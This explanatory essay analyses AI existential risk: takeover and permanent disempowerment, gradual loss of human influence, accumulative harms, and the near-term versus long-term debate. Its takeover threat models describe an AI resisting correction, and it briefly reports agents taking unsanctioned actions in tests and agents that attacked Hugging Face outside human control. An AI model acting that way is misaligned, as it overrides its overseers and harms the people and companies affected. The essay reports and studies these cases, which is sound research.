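The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI would not have to kill everyone in one attack. Conquerors usually kill only enough people to make the rest give up. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control this way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. The Observatory also sees no reason for an advanced AI to limit itself to the three threats RAND chose.

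This is the best criticism of the study, because it shows that the difficulty of killing isolated survivors matters much less if the AI already controls the world. One commenter on the article objected that it changed the question, since RAND had asked only about extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't justify taking the study as reassurance about AI takeover in general.

Rotterdam is an imperfect example of permanent loss, since the Dutch got their country back five years later, mainly because powerful allies abroad were still fighting. A takeover of the whole world would be more likely to last because nobody outside would be left to help. That is much harder to achieve than one country's surrender, and the Observatory doesn't explain how an AI would do it.

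### Industrial growth and the biosphere

Vermeer writes that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. This may be true of the three the team studied, but an AI that kept expanding its industry could make Earth uninhabitable without aiming to. It might clear forests for power stations, use up fresh water or change the atmosphere. It would also produce waste heat, which is the easiest effect to calculate because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat.

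This calculation is a rough illustration, not a published forecast. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight, and 1% of that is about 1,200 terawatts, or 2.4 watts for every square metre of the planet's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 4 watts of heating per square metre and eventually warms Earth by about 3°C. By the same proportion, 1,200 terawatts of waste heat would warm it by roughly 2°C.

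Energy use has to double about six times to reach that level. The table shows how long this takes if energy use doubles every year, and if it grows by 2.3% a year, doubling about every 30 years.

| Doublings | Energy use, in terawatts | Eventual warming from waste heat | Time if use doubles yearly | Time at 2.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | about 0.03°C | – | – |
| 3 | 160 | about 0.3°C | 3 years | about 90 years |
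| 6 | 1,280 | about 2°C | 6 years | about 180 years |
| 9 | 10,240 | about 17°C | 9 years | about 270 years |

The calculation assumes that all the extra energy adds heat to Earth, as nuclear fusion or solar power beamed from space would. Ordinary solar panels and wind turbines mostly use energy that would have warmed the planet anyway. The calculation also leaves out any extra greenhouse gases and treats warming as proportional to heat, which is doubtful by the last row. The temperatures are those Earth would eventually reach, but the oceans would delay part of the warming by decades.

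Two degrees of warming would be harmful but far from fatal to humanity. If growth continued, though, only three more doublings could make much of the planet too hot for people and most crops. An AI would have its own reason to stop at some point, since computers need cooling, but machines could keep working in conditions that would ruin farming. An AI might also move its industry into space, if that didn't take too many resources.

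Doubling every year is an extreme assumption. In the first year, the AI would have to add as much energy supply as humanity now has in total, and build the mines and factories needed to do so. Robots that built more robots might eventually manage this, but nothing like them exists. Growth of 2.3% a year would produce the same heat without any runaway AI, and people would have more than a century to anticipate it. They would also suffer from the warming themselves and could decide to stop the growth. If they had lost control, the growth would continue for as long as it served the AI's goals.

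### Survival without influence

An AI might refuse to give power back even if it had no reason to kill people. Sienicki and Sienicki describe permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of restoring it. They note that people could be alive and even prosperous when this happens. It could also happen without an acute disaster, if people handed decisions to AI and then lost the institutions and alternatives they would need to take those decisions back.

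Suppose an AI ran the economy, gave everyone food, medicine and entertainment, and prevented anyone from building another AI. People could live well for centuries. But if the AI later decided to use their farmland for something else, they would have no way to resist. Because their survival would depend entirely on the AI continuing to support them, this outcome is less secure than it seems, even if all that matters is that humanity survives.

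Whether permanent disempowerment would be a catastrophe also depends on what people value. Bostrom thinks humanity must keep its chance of a much better future, while others might think surviving in comfort is enough. Carlsmith puts the probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe at 95%, but that estimate is partly a value judgement, so people who share his expectations about AI could reasonably give a lower figure.

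### Permanent rule by a few people

A small group of people could also use obedient AI to take permanent power over the rest of humanity. The group would still control its systems, so this would not be runaway AI, but everyone else would have as little say as if an AI had taken control. Researchers often call this outcome "lock-in" because one set of rulers or values becomes fixed.

Dictators have always depended on soldiers who can refuse to shoot, officials who can leak plans, and tax collectors who can stop working. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the main functions of a state would reduce how many people have to cooperate for someone to seize or consolidate power. An intelligence explosion could also let a state turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to attack before that happened. Inside a country, people with secret access to the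 best systems could use them to persuade key decision-makers.

The death of a ruler has been another limit on tyranny. An AI might weaken that limit too, by enforcing a dead ruler's instructions or keeping an approved line of successors in place. Such a regime would still have more ways to fail than rule by a single AI, because rulers quarrel, change their minds and have children who disagree with them. By the earlier arithmetic, even a small steady chance of reform would eventually end the regime, so to make it permanent the rulers would have to remove that chance as well as win power.

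Chan and colleagues also describe forces that could limit the concentration of power. If AI technology spreads quickly, it may keep any single group from getting far enough ahead to dominate, and some advances could help defenders more than attackers. But quick spread would also put dangerous systems in more hands, and precautions against that could concentrate power. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* gives the example of surveillance that is necessary to stop rogue actors from using dangerous AI but then expands to other purposes. A single, closely guarded AI project might also be easier to control than ten competing ones, while giving its managers more power than anyone should have.

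### Would a future run by AI be a total loss?

So far, the argument has treated a future without people, or without people in charge, as a great loss. In a strictly human-centred ethics, only humans have intrinsic value, so a future without people would have no value, whatever the machines built or discovered. If people survived without influence, the value of the future would depend on how well they lived.

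Under ethical views that value more than just humans, a civilisation of AI systems might contain a great deal of value after humans had gone, if some of those systems could enjoy their existence. Owe and Baum include sentient AI, if it is possible, among the things that might be valuable for their own sake, though they found in 2021 that nobody had yet considered what it would mean to sustain such systems. Baum and Owe write that runaway AI could remake the world in incredibly good or incredibly bad ways, depending on its design.

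This possibility also complicates the argument that whales and forests will eventually need a technological civilisation to take them into space, because that civilisation would not have to be human. An AI that cared about other species could take them there, perhaps better than people would. But an AI that covered Earth in power stations would destroy them long before the Sun did.

However, it would be reckless to count on a good outcome. An AI could be extremely capable and have no experiences, in which case a galaxy full of its machines might be worth nothing on either kind of ethics. It could also create systems that suffer, which would be worse than an empty universe. If there were a 10% chance that an AI-run future would be as valuable as a human one and a 90% chance that it would be worthless, replacing humanity would lose 90% of the future's expected value. Even if the successors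 led wonderful lives, that would not excuse killing the people already alive.

Ethical views that extend beyond humans matter more for deciding what people should do with control if they keep it. A human-led expansion into space could be very good for humans and terrible for other beings, for instance if settlers took factory farming with them. Baum and Owe therefore think that building AI to serve only human values may be a mistake, though they accept that the alternatives may be hard to put into practice. People also disagree about what those alternatives should protect. For example, someone who values species partly for their evolutionary history would not accept an artificial ecosystem as a replacement for a natural one, even if the two looked identical.

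## How long-term damage could build up without a runaway system

Humanity could also lose its long-term prospects without an intelligence explosion or an AI takeover. Ordinary harms from AI could weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived. Or people could gradually lose their influence as AI takes over the work that makes companies and governments need them. Neither path requires an AI that seeks power or resists shutdown.

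### From many harms to one collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes a decisive route to existential catastrophe from an accumulative one. On the decisive route, one abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI, brings about the catastrophe. On the accumulative route, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a further event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, where emissions that seem minor individually add up to a significant total.

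Harms accumulate when they happen faster than society can repair them. Suppose that each disruption destroys 10 of the 100 units of a country's capacity to cope with emergencies, and that the country can rebuild 5 units a year. It can fully recover from a disruption every two years, but with one every year it loses a net 5 units annually and has no capacity left after about 20 years. The capacity would run out sooner if the damage also slowed the rebuilding, for example because people no longer trusted the government leading it.

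Kasirzadeh's scenario takes place in 2040, when AI runs much of daily life. She calls it the "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its harms:

- **Manipulation.** AI systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it to their reactions. Fake content makes rational public debate nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity.** Criminals hijack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell whether a message from a friend is genuine.
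- **Surveillance and erosion of trust.** People censor themselves because they assume that someone is watching.
- **Economic destabilisation.** Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.
- **Rights infringement.** AI systems gather personal data on a huge scale and single people out for unjustified scrutiny.

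These harms can make one another worse. If citizens resist surveillance, for instance, a government may respond with more of it, which weakens democratic institutions further.

The collapse begins when an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to work together to restore order. AI failures spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

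The trigger is a weak point in this story. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but losing power grids on three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. This makes it hard to tell how much of the collapse comes from the accumulated damage and how much from the attack.

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent, and the pandemic is an awkward example because most economies recovered from it. She wants researchers to test her hypothesis with computer simulations. Without them, the scenario is a plausible account of how known harms might combine,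 but it gives little idea of how likely they are to do so.

### Why institutions serve people

A second argument better explains why the loss might last. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, strike and boycott. They think a larger reason is that these institutions need human work and thought to function. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. If AI supplied that work and thought instead, institutions would be under less pressure to serve people, even if every AI did exactly what its user asked.

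In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and pay for work has stayed at around 60% of output for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people get that money by working. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to know what to calculate. AI might do the tasks and also decide which ones need doing. If so, a company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and fewer people would train for careers they expected AI to take over.

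In the milder version of this future, people get richer, perhaps through shares or state payments, but lose relative influence. Suppose their total income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They can buy twice as much of anything whose price stays the same, but their share of all income falls from 100% to 2%. In the harsher version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, so even necessities become too expensive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar path from widespread AI use to lost jobs and unmet basic needs. It places much of the remedy in how society adopts AI and provides for people, rather than in AI laboratories.

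Culture depends on people because ideas have always needed human minds to spread, so a belief that destroyed the communities holding it tended to die with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough review notes, calls this one of the paper's best points, because culture has therefore had to keep people productive, and so alive. If AI systems could create, spread and consume culture, a harmful ideology could outlast its human followers. Bailey and Schneider, in *The real long-term dangers of AI*, likewise see harm to people's freedom to think as the main danger.

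Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later AI models, and a few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models imitate it. The harm was small, and Sydney is only a partial example of culture that survives without people, because it became famous through people's fascination with it.

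States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong page wanted more concrete evidence of this kind, and rentier states are the best the paper has. Norway, however, earns a great deal from oil and has remained democratic, probably because its democracy was well established before the oil arrived. This suggests people could protect themselves by strengthening institutions before losing their economic importance.

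Fixing one part of the problem can make another part worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still afford to live. But they would then depend on the state for that income, while the state would no longer need their taxes.

### Farms, forests and infrastructure

Long-term damage could also build up through the way people use AI to manage the natural world. In *Artificial Intelligence, Systemic Risks, and Sustainability*, Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021) found that AI use was spreading around the world in farming, forestry and marine management. They identified four systemic risks in these fields: biased systems that distribute resources unfairly, unequal access to the benefits, failures that cascade from one system to another, and efficiency gains that reduce resilience.

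The last two matter most for the distant future. Suppose a region has 100 farms, each with a one in 20 chance of losing its harvest in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, about five farms fail each year and the others can make up for them. If all 100 follow the same AI system and its errors ruin them together, the average loss is the same, but about once in 20 years the region has no harvest. A farmer deciding whether to use the system might notice only that it raised yields in normal years.

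One region's lost harvest is not an existential catastrophe, because other regions can send food. The danger would be much greater if a few systems managed most of the world's food supply, or if their errors destroyed something hard to replace, such as fertile soil.

In *Our New Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, Robbins and van Wynsberghe (2022) are concerned with dependence on AI itself. They argue that AI is becoming infrastructure, like the electricity grid. People build other services on it and rarely notice it until it breaks. When Facebook, which relies on AI throughout, went down in 2021, many businesses in Ghana could not operate.

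Infrastructure is also hard to replace, even when something better exists. Suppose electricity from a new coal plant costs £70 a unit: £40 for construction and £30 for fuel and upkeep. A clean plant costs £50 a unit in total. Anyone starting afresh would build the clean plant, but someone who already owned the coal plant would have to spend £50 to save £30. This is "carbon lock-in", in which past choices make it difficult to cut emissions later. Robbins and van Wynsberghe fear the same will happen with AI's data centres, mines, cooling water and electronic waste.

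Their evidence is stronger on whether the problem exists than on how large it is. They say that AI's full environmental impact is unknown, and several of their figures cover all digital technology or all electronic waste rather than AI alone. Bolte and colleagues add that people who assess one AI system at a time tend to overlook its indirect effects on the environment. More than 100 organisations have since signed *Within Bounds*, the Green Screen Coalition's demand that AI stay within planetary boundaries.

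Power stations and data centres wear out, so this kind of lock-in usually lasts decades. It affects the distant future mainly through damage that outlasts the equipment, such as carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or the extinction of species. It could also make society slower to correct other mistakes. AI Now Institute's *Too Big to Fail* argues that pursuing ever-larger AI was a choice, and that it kept a few technology firms in control of the market. A government that relied on those firms might find it hard to regulate them.

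### Would societies correct course?

Kulveit and colleagues think people might see what was happening and still fail to stop it, because each company or country would have good reasons to carry on. A country that limited AI could fall behind its rivals, and the more money a limit cost, the harder companies would try to get round it. They could also use their profits to change the law and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

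Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, considers such scenarios unlikely to unfold as described. He objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that increases the danger but leave out feedback that would limit it. People have often fought technology that threatened them. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike for rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

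This is a good criticism of Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which years of worsening harm lead to no effective reform. It is less fair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss why resistance might fail. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and AI would remove that need. Resistance is therefore likely to work best while people still do most of the work. It may also be dangerous, since Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives.

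Some critics reply that people with trustworthy AI could ask it where a policy would lead, and reject any policy that would leave them powerless. This advice would help people who didn't know about the danger, but it would help less if everyone could see the danger and whoever stopped first would be put at a serious disadvantage. AI might make an agreement to stop easier to negotiate and enforce, though, and Kulveit and colleagues suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests.

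When Kulveit posted the paper on a discussion forum, Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual, peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence in the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, and the economy still needed human workers, so their descendants could make a living. Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history as a warning that owning wealth is not enough to keep power when someone else controls a faster-growing source of it.

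### When dependence becomes permanent

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that dependence does not always lead to disempowerment. People depend on electricity, for example, but can still vote on how to produce it. People can also keep formal authority after losing real influence. A parliament might have the legal right to switch off the AI that collects its taxes, but be unable to use that right because nobody else knows how to collect them. If parliament could train new tax collectors in ten years, the loss would be hard to reverse but not permanent.

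In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people could not rebuild what they had given up, because an AI-run security force would predict protests and stop them before they could threaten the state. The outcome would closely resemble a takeover, though no AI had planned one.

Kasirzadeh's argument requires only moderately capable AI but gives little reason to expect permanent damage. Kulveit and colleagues better explain why damage could be permanent, but their argument requires AI that can replace people in nearly all work, including policing and government. That AI does not have to arrive quickly. They quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. This is one person's judgement, and the path he considers most likely requires automated industries that can sustain themselves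 without people.

### What people could measure

*Gradual Disempowerment* proposes several ways to track human influence. All would be useful, but each could mislead.

| Proposed measure | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|
| AI's share of economic output | AI's earnings go to its owners, so they are hard to separate from ordinary profits |
| Share of major company decisions that AI mainly makes | A manager who approves every AI recommendation still seems to be in charge |
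| Share of popular content that AI mainly creates | People may prefer this content and still control what AI creates |
| Complexity of new laws | Laws can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI |

Wages could be especially misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Wages can rise at first because the remaining human tasks become more valuable, as long as there are enough of them for the available workers. A government that waited for wages to fall might therefore act too late. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises a similar concern that people in armed forces might hand over authority before anyone detected the change. It suggests looking for slow trends over long periods.

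The most direct evidence so far is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a large study of real conversations with AI assistants. Some assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions that depended on the user's values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Some users treated the assistant as an authority. Among users who gave feedback, conversations with the potential to disempower people became more common over time, but the reasons are uncertain and these users may not be typical. Someone who lets an AI write a difficult message can also still stop using it. The study is therefore better evidence that people defer to AI than that institutions no longer need people.

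*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a more precise definition of this kind of loss:

disempowerment = value attainable without the adviser − value expected with the adviser

Both values depend on what the person wanted before the advice began. Under the model's assumptions, a person can achieve less and less through their own choices as the adviser's influence grows, even if their aims stay the same. The model leaves out advice that changes what people want, which is probably harder to detect.

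On either argument, a harm's immediate size is a poor guide to its long-term importance. A fraud that costs millions but leads banks to improve their security may do no lasting damage. A popular service could matter more if it leaves a government unable to function without its supplier, although no one would report that as an accident. Kasirzadeh therefore wants regulators in different sectors to share information about how harms combine, alongside central oversight of the most advanced AI.

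## How near-term harms differ from long-term risk

Researchers who study AI's effects on society have often divided into two camps. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls them presentists and futurists. Presentists want to focus on AI that exists now or will soon, while futurists want to focus on AI that might one day transform the world.

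The field has had futurists since it began. Early researchers such as Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. When that didn't happen, most researchers moved to narrow systems that each did one job, and many came to see talk of human-level AI as bad for their reputations. The split between futurists and researchers working on narrow systems grew sharper in the 2010s. Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, began to yield useful products, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) led many people to take the idea of an AI takeover seriously.

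The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about "overpopulation on Mars". Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away did not deserve attention. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that AI that far away could still deserve attention.

According to Baum, presentists and futurists reason in opposite directions. Presentists start with existing AI and ask how it affects society. Many futurists start with a concern for the distant future, look for anything that could change it, and identify AI as one such thing, along with nuclear war and global warming. The idea that everyone counts equally can lead to either position. It is a reason to oppose software that leads to harsher prison sentences for African Americans. But if "everyone" includes all the people who might live later, it is also a reason to give that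 software much lower priority than anything that could end civilisation.

Baum would rather divide people into those who develop AI to benefit society and those who develop it for its intellectual interest. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, also call the near-term/long-term split a mistake. They argue that the policies and research directions people choose now could affect how later AI turns out, and that people working on today's problems could learn from the other camp's forecasts. Both papers try to reconcile the camps, but neither examines whether "near-term" and "long-term" accurately describe what divides them.

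### One pair of labels, several differences

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, do ask, and they conclude that writers use the two labels for four different things:

- capability, or whether the concern is today's AI or something much more advanced
- time until impact, or whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future
- certainty, or how well people understand the problem
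- extremity, or how large the effects could be.

These differences are matters of degree, and a problem can be high on one and low on another. Writers often switch between them without noticing. In one definition that Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, near-term issues are those society faces today, while long-term issues are those that arise only, or mostly, once AI is much more advanced. This defines near-term issues by date but long-term issues by capability, so a harm that today's AI will cause in 2060 fits neither category.

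The confusion has also led people to argue past each other. Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet.

Permanence is another difference that matters for an argument about sustainability. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention how long consequences last, but they don't give it a dimension of its own. It needs one because when a harm begins doesn't determine how long it lasts, and a harm that begins tomorrow could be permanent.

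Near-term harms and long-term risk also differ in the type of evidence available. People can be equally unsure about both, but for different reasons. They may not know how biased a company's software is because nobody has tested it, though someone could do so next month. With the question of whether a superintelligent AI would take over, they may be unsure because there is no safe way to find out.

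### Four cases

The table compares four cases on all six. The entries for the pandemic and the takeover are judgements based on the evidence in earlier sections, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them.

| | Biased hiring system | Data-centre electricity use | AI-assisted pandemic | Runaway takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Today's | Today's | Today's or somewhat greater | Much greater than today's |
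| Time until impact | Already happening | Already happening | Could be soon | Disputed, from a few years to never |
| Certainty | High that it happens, lower on how often | High for total use, lower for AI's share | Low to moderate | Low |
| Extremity | Serious for the people it rejects | A small part of climate change | Many millions of deaths, conceivably extinction | Up to extinction |
| Permanence | Mostly reversible | Decades for equipment, far longer for carbon dioxide | Deaths are final, but civilisation would probably survive most pandemics | Permanent if people never regain control |
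| Main evidence | Controlled tests, records of decisions | Electricity data, satellite tracking, projections | Past pandemics, tests of how much AI helps | Theory, analogies, early warnings |

The hiring system is near-term in every row, and the takeover is long-term in every row except perhaps the one about time. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are least useful for the other two cases, which are mixed.

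#### Hiring

Suppose a company wants to find good employees and trains software to rank job applicants by how closely they resemble people it hired in the past. If its managers used to favour men, the software may learn to copy that preference. This is a version of a problem from the argument about losing control, in which developers reward a system for something that only roughly matches what they want.

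A biased hiring system can seriously harm the people it turns down, and it can affect far more of them than one prejudiced manager could. But the company can correct the software or stop using it. Someone who loses a career because of it may never get those years back, though the loss doesn't threaten society's survival.

#### Electricity

The International Energy Agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, about 1.5% of world demand. It expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3%, close to the 945 TWh it projected earlier in *Energy demand from AI*.

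Much of this electricity is not for AI. The IEA says that consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, while total data-centre consumption grew by 17%, and it expects the AI-focused centres to triple their use by 2030. The energy trade publication Enlit puts their 2030 use at 465 TWh, so their 2025 use would be about a third of that, or 155 TWh.

| | 2025 | 2030 (projected) |
|---|---|---|
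| AI-focused data centres | about 155 TWh | 465 TWh |
| Other data centres | about 330 TWh | 485 TWh |
| AI-focused share | about 32% | about 49% |

On these figures, AI-focused centres would account for two-thirds of the growth. The split is only a rough guide to AI's consumption, because ordinary data centres can run AI too.

AI's future energy use is hard to predict because efficiency and demand are both changing quickly. The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query, those queries would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. But generating video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as answering a simple question, and these uses are growing.

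The IEA expects data centres' emissions to double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or about 2% of emissions from the world's electricity supply. A century at that rate would add 35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide and warm Earth by about 0.016°C, at roughly 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. This rough estimate would be too low if use kept growing, but it suggests that data centres at anything like this scale would cause only a small part of global warming.

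Data centres matter much more in some places than in others. The IEA expects them to cause nearly half of the rise in American electricity demand, and they could raise prices where supply is short. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI could also save more than 13 exajoules by 2035, about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, if companies overcome the obstacles to adopting them. That is about 3,600 TWh, nearly four times what data centres would use in 2030. These savings are only potential, though, while much of the consumption is already happening.

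#### A pandemic and a takeover

A pandemic that someone started with AI's help would have features of both near-term harms and long-term risk. It wouldn't require an AI to escape human control, and developers already take precautions against it. But it could kill more people than any other present use of AI and, in an extreme case, contribute to extinction. People concerned only with current technology or only with extreme risks would therefore both have reason to work on preventing it.

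A takeover would need abilities that no current system has shown, including keeping control against determined human opposition. It is also the only one of the four in which the AI itself would resist correction. A biased hiring system doesn't do this, though the company that sells it might try to hide the bias and stop anyone from replacing the system.

### Counting harms and arguing about them

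Researchers can study a hiring system by repeating the same test many times. Suppose they submit 1,000 pairs of applications, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and the software shortlists 300 of the men and 240 of the women. A gap this large would appear by chance in only about one test in 400, so the names very probably caused it. If 50,000 women applied each year, the software would wrongly keep about 3,000 off the shortlist. The same method works for any system that testers can send applications to.

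Records of real decisions show what happened to actual applicants, but those applicants differ in education and experience, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the software. Counts of reported incidents include only the cases that someone noticed, and a person whom software unfairly rejects may never find out.

The evidence on AI's electricity use is good but partly indirect. The IEA uses satellites to track the construction of AI data centres, but it says there are no comprehensive statistics on how often or how intensively people use AI, and it wants technology companies to disclose more. Its figure for 2030 comes from a model. Evidence about a present harm can therefore include a good deal of forecasting.

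Natural outbreaks have a long history, but AI is not known to have helped start a pandemic. Researchers can test whether novices do better at laboratory tasks with an AI than without one. They can't ethically let anyone make a weapon, so they have to estimate how much a gain on those tasks would raise the real danger.

Nobody can run a controlled test of an AI takeover, and the fact that none has happened is weak evidence about the risk. Suppose AI systems of a certain ability ran for three years without taking over. If the chance of a takeover were 63% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of three years without one. At the usual 95% confidence level, three safe years would therefore rule out only annual risks above 63%. They would also be weak evidence about the more capable systems that came next.

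The case for taking a takeover seriously depends on models of self-improvement, comparisons with other species and early warnings from weaker systems. Some of these warnings are counts of incidents. AISI's count of test runs with unsanctioned actions, for example, is the same kind of evidence as a count of biased decisions. But it takes more argument to get from AISI's count to the harm, because an agent that breaks into a database has completed only one of the many steps a takeover would require, whereas a biased rejection is already a harm.

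This gives well-documented harms a sometimes undeserved advantage in public debate. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an undated article from the University of Cambridge, points out that work on present harms tends to follow highly publicised mistakes. Responding after mistakes is reasonable for problems people can fix, but it would be terrible for a permanent one. But the severity of an imagined outcome doesn't make weak evidence stronger, and people who warn about takeovers still have to defend each step of their argument.

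### Present systems, lasting effects

Some effects of today's AI could last a long time. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether current algorithms could make inequality irreversible, and whether systems that need large amounts of data might permanently change what people expect to keep private. The Cambridge article describes how biased decisions, lost jobs and the growing power of technology companies could reinforce one another and lock in much more extreme global inequality.

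The concern is reasonable, but "long-lasting" can mean very different lengths of time. Inequality that lasted 80 years would affect someone's whole life but be brief compared with the thousands or millions of years in the argument about sustainability. Neither source explains why the inequality would last that long, and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms has a similar gap.

Technology can outlast the period it was designed for. Baum's later paper, *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), gives the example of the B-52H, an American bomber from the 1960s that is due to remain in service through the 2050s. In 2016, some US nuclear weapon systems still used floppy disks from the 1970s. If the air force installed a current AI system in the bomber and never replaced it, near-term AI would still be helping to choose targets decades from now.

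Rules and institutions can last even longer. The United Nations Security Council still has the five permanent members it had in 1945, because countries can't reach the consensus needed to change them. Decisions about who oversees AI could be just as hard to undo, even if the people who make them are thinking only about today's systems.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, add that "near-term" is a strange name for bias and discrimination, which will be around for the foreseeable future. They also object that "near-term" can suggest that people who work on discrimination are short-sighted, while "long-term" implies that people who work on AI takeovers see further than everyone else.

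### Long-term systems, short forecasts

"Long-term" has become a misleading description of when these risks might arise. In 2020, one of the most ambitious forecasts of AI able to transform society, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, gave a median estimate of about three decades away. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reports that many forecasts were by then for less than ten years. He proposes dropping "long-term" because it is confusing to use the word for something that many leading experts think could happen this decade.

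Forecasts since then have mostly strengthened his point. OpenAI's target and Clark's forecast both put major steps towards automating AI research before the end of 2028, though neither is a forecast of a takeover. But Häggström notes that people closer to the AI companies in San Francisco tend to give shorter estimates, and the academics whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected bigger obstacles. The short forecasts are not settled, but they are common enough that "long-term" no longer describes what many people in the field expect.

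Forecasts that a takeover could come soon also change the ethical argument. Häggström still accepts the case for protecting distant generations, but he is now less keen to use it in public. He thinks it is simpler to say that AI might kill us and the people we love within a few years. That is a good reason to prevent a takeover and avoids the disputes over discounting and future people, but it leaves out the claim about long-term sustainability.

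Owe and Baum avoid some of this confusion by using "long-term AI" to mean AI with a certain level of capability, no matter when it arrives. Their definition is consistent, but it differs from the ordinary meaning of the words, so a reader who sees "long-term risk" will probably assume there is plenty of time.

### The years in between

Dividing AI risks into near-term and long-term makes it easy to overlook those in between. In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (2019), the legal scholar Edward Parson and his colleagues pointed to the medium term, when AI might greatly change how people live while remaining mostly under human control. They thought it received much less attention than either today's problems or superintelligence.

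In a 2020 paper, Baum defined near-term AI as AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building, long-term AI as AI with at least human-level general intelligence, and medium-term AI as everything in between. He suggested that both presentists, who focus on near-term AI, and futurists, who focus on long-term AI, might care about medium-term AI, and gave autonomous weapons as an example. Presentists worry about whether such weapons can tell soldiers from civilians, while futurists worry that the weapons might start an arms race that continues until someone builds long-term AI.

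He admitted that the opposite could happen. The medium term might be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest presentists and not extreme enough to interest futurists. This is more likely if the medium term is long. If human-level AI were 500 years away, few people who care about present harms would have much use for discussing what leads up to it.

By autumn 2026, the medium term looks more like the present than a dead zone. Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision, which fits Parson and his colleagues' description well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit it less well, because they were outside human control for several days. Both camps have reason to care about that attack, since it harmed a company and exposed private records, and was also an early sign of how people might lose control of more capable systems.

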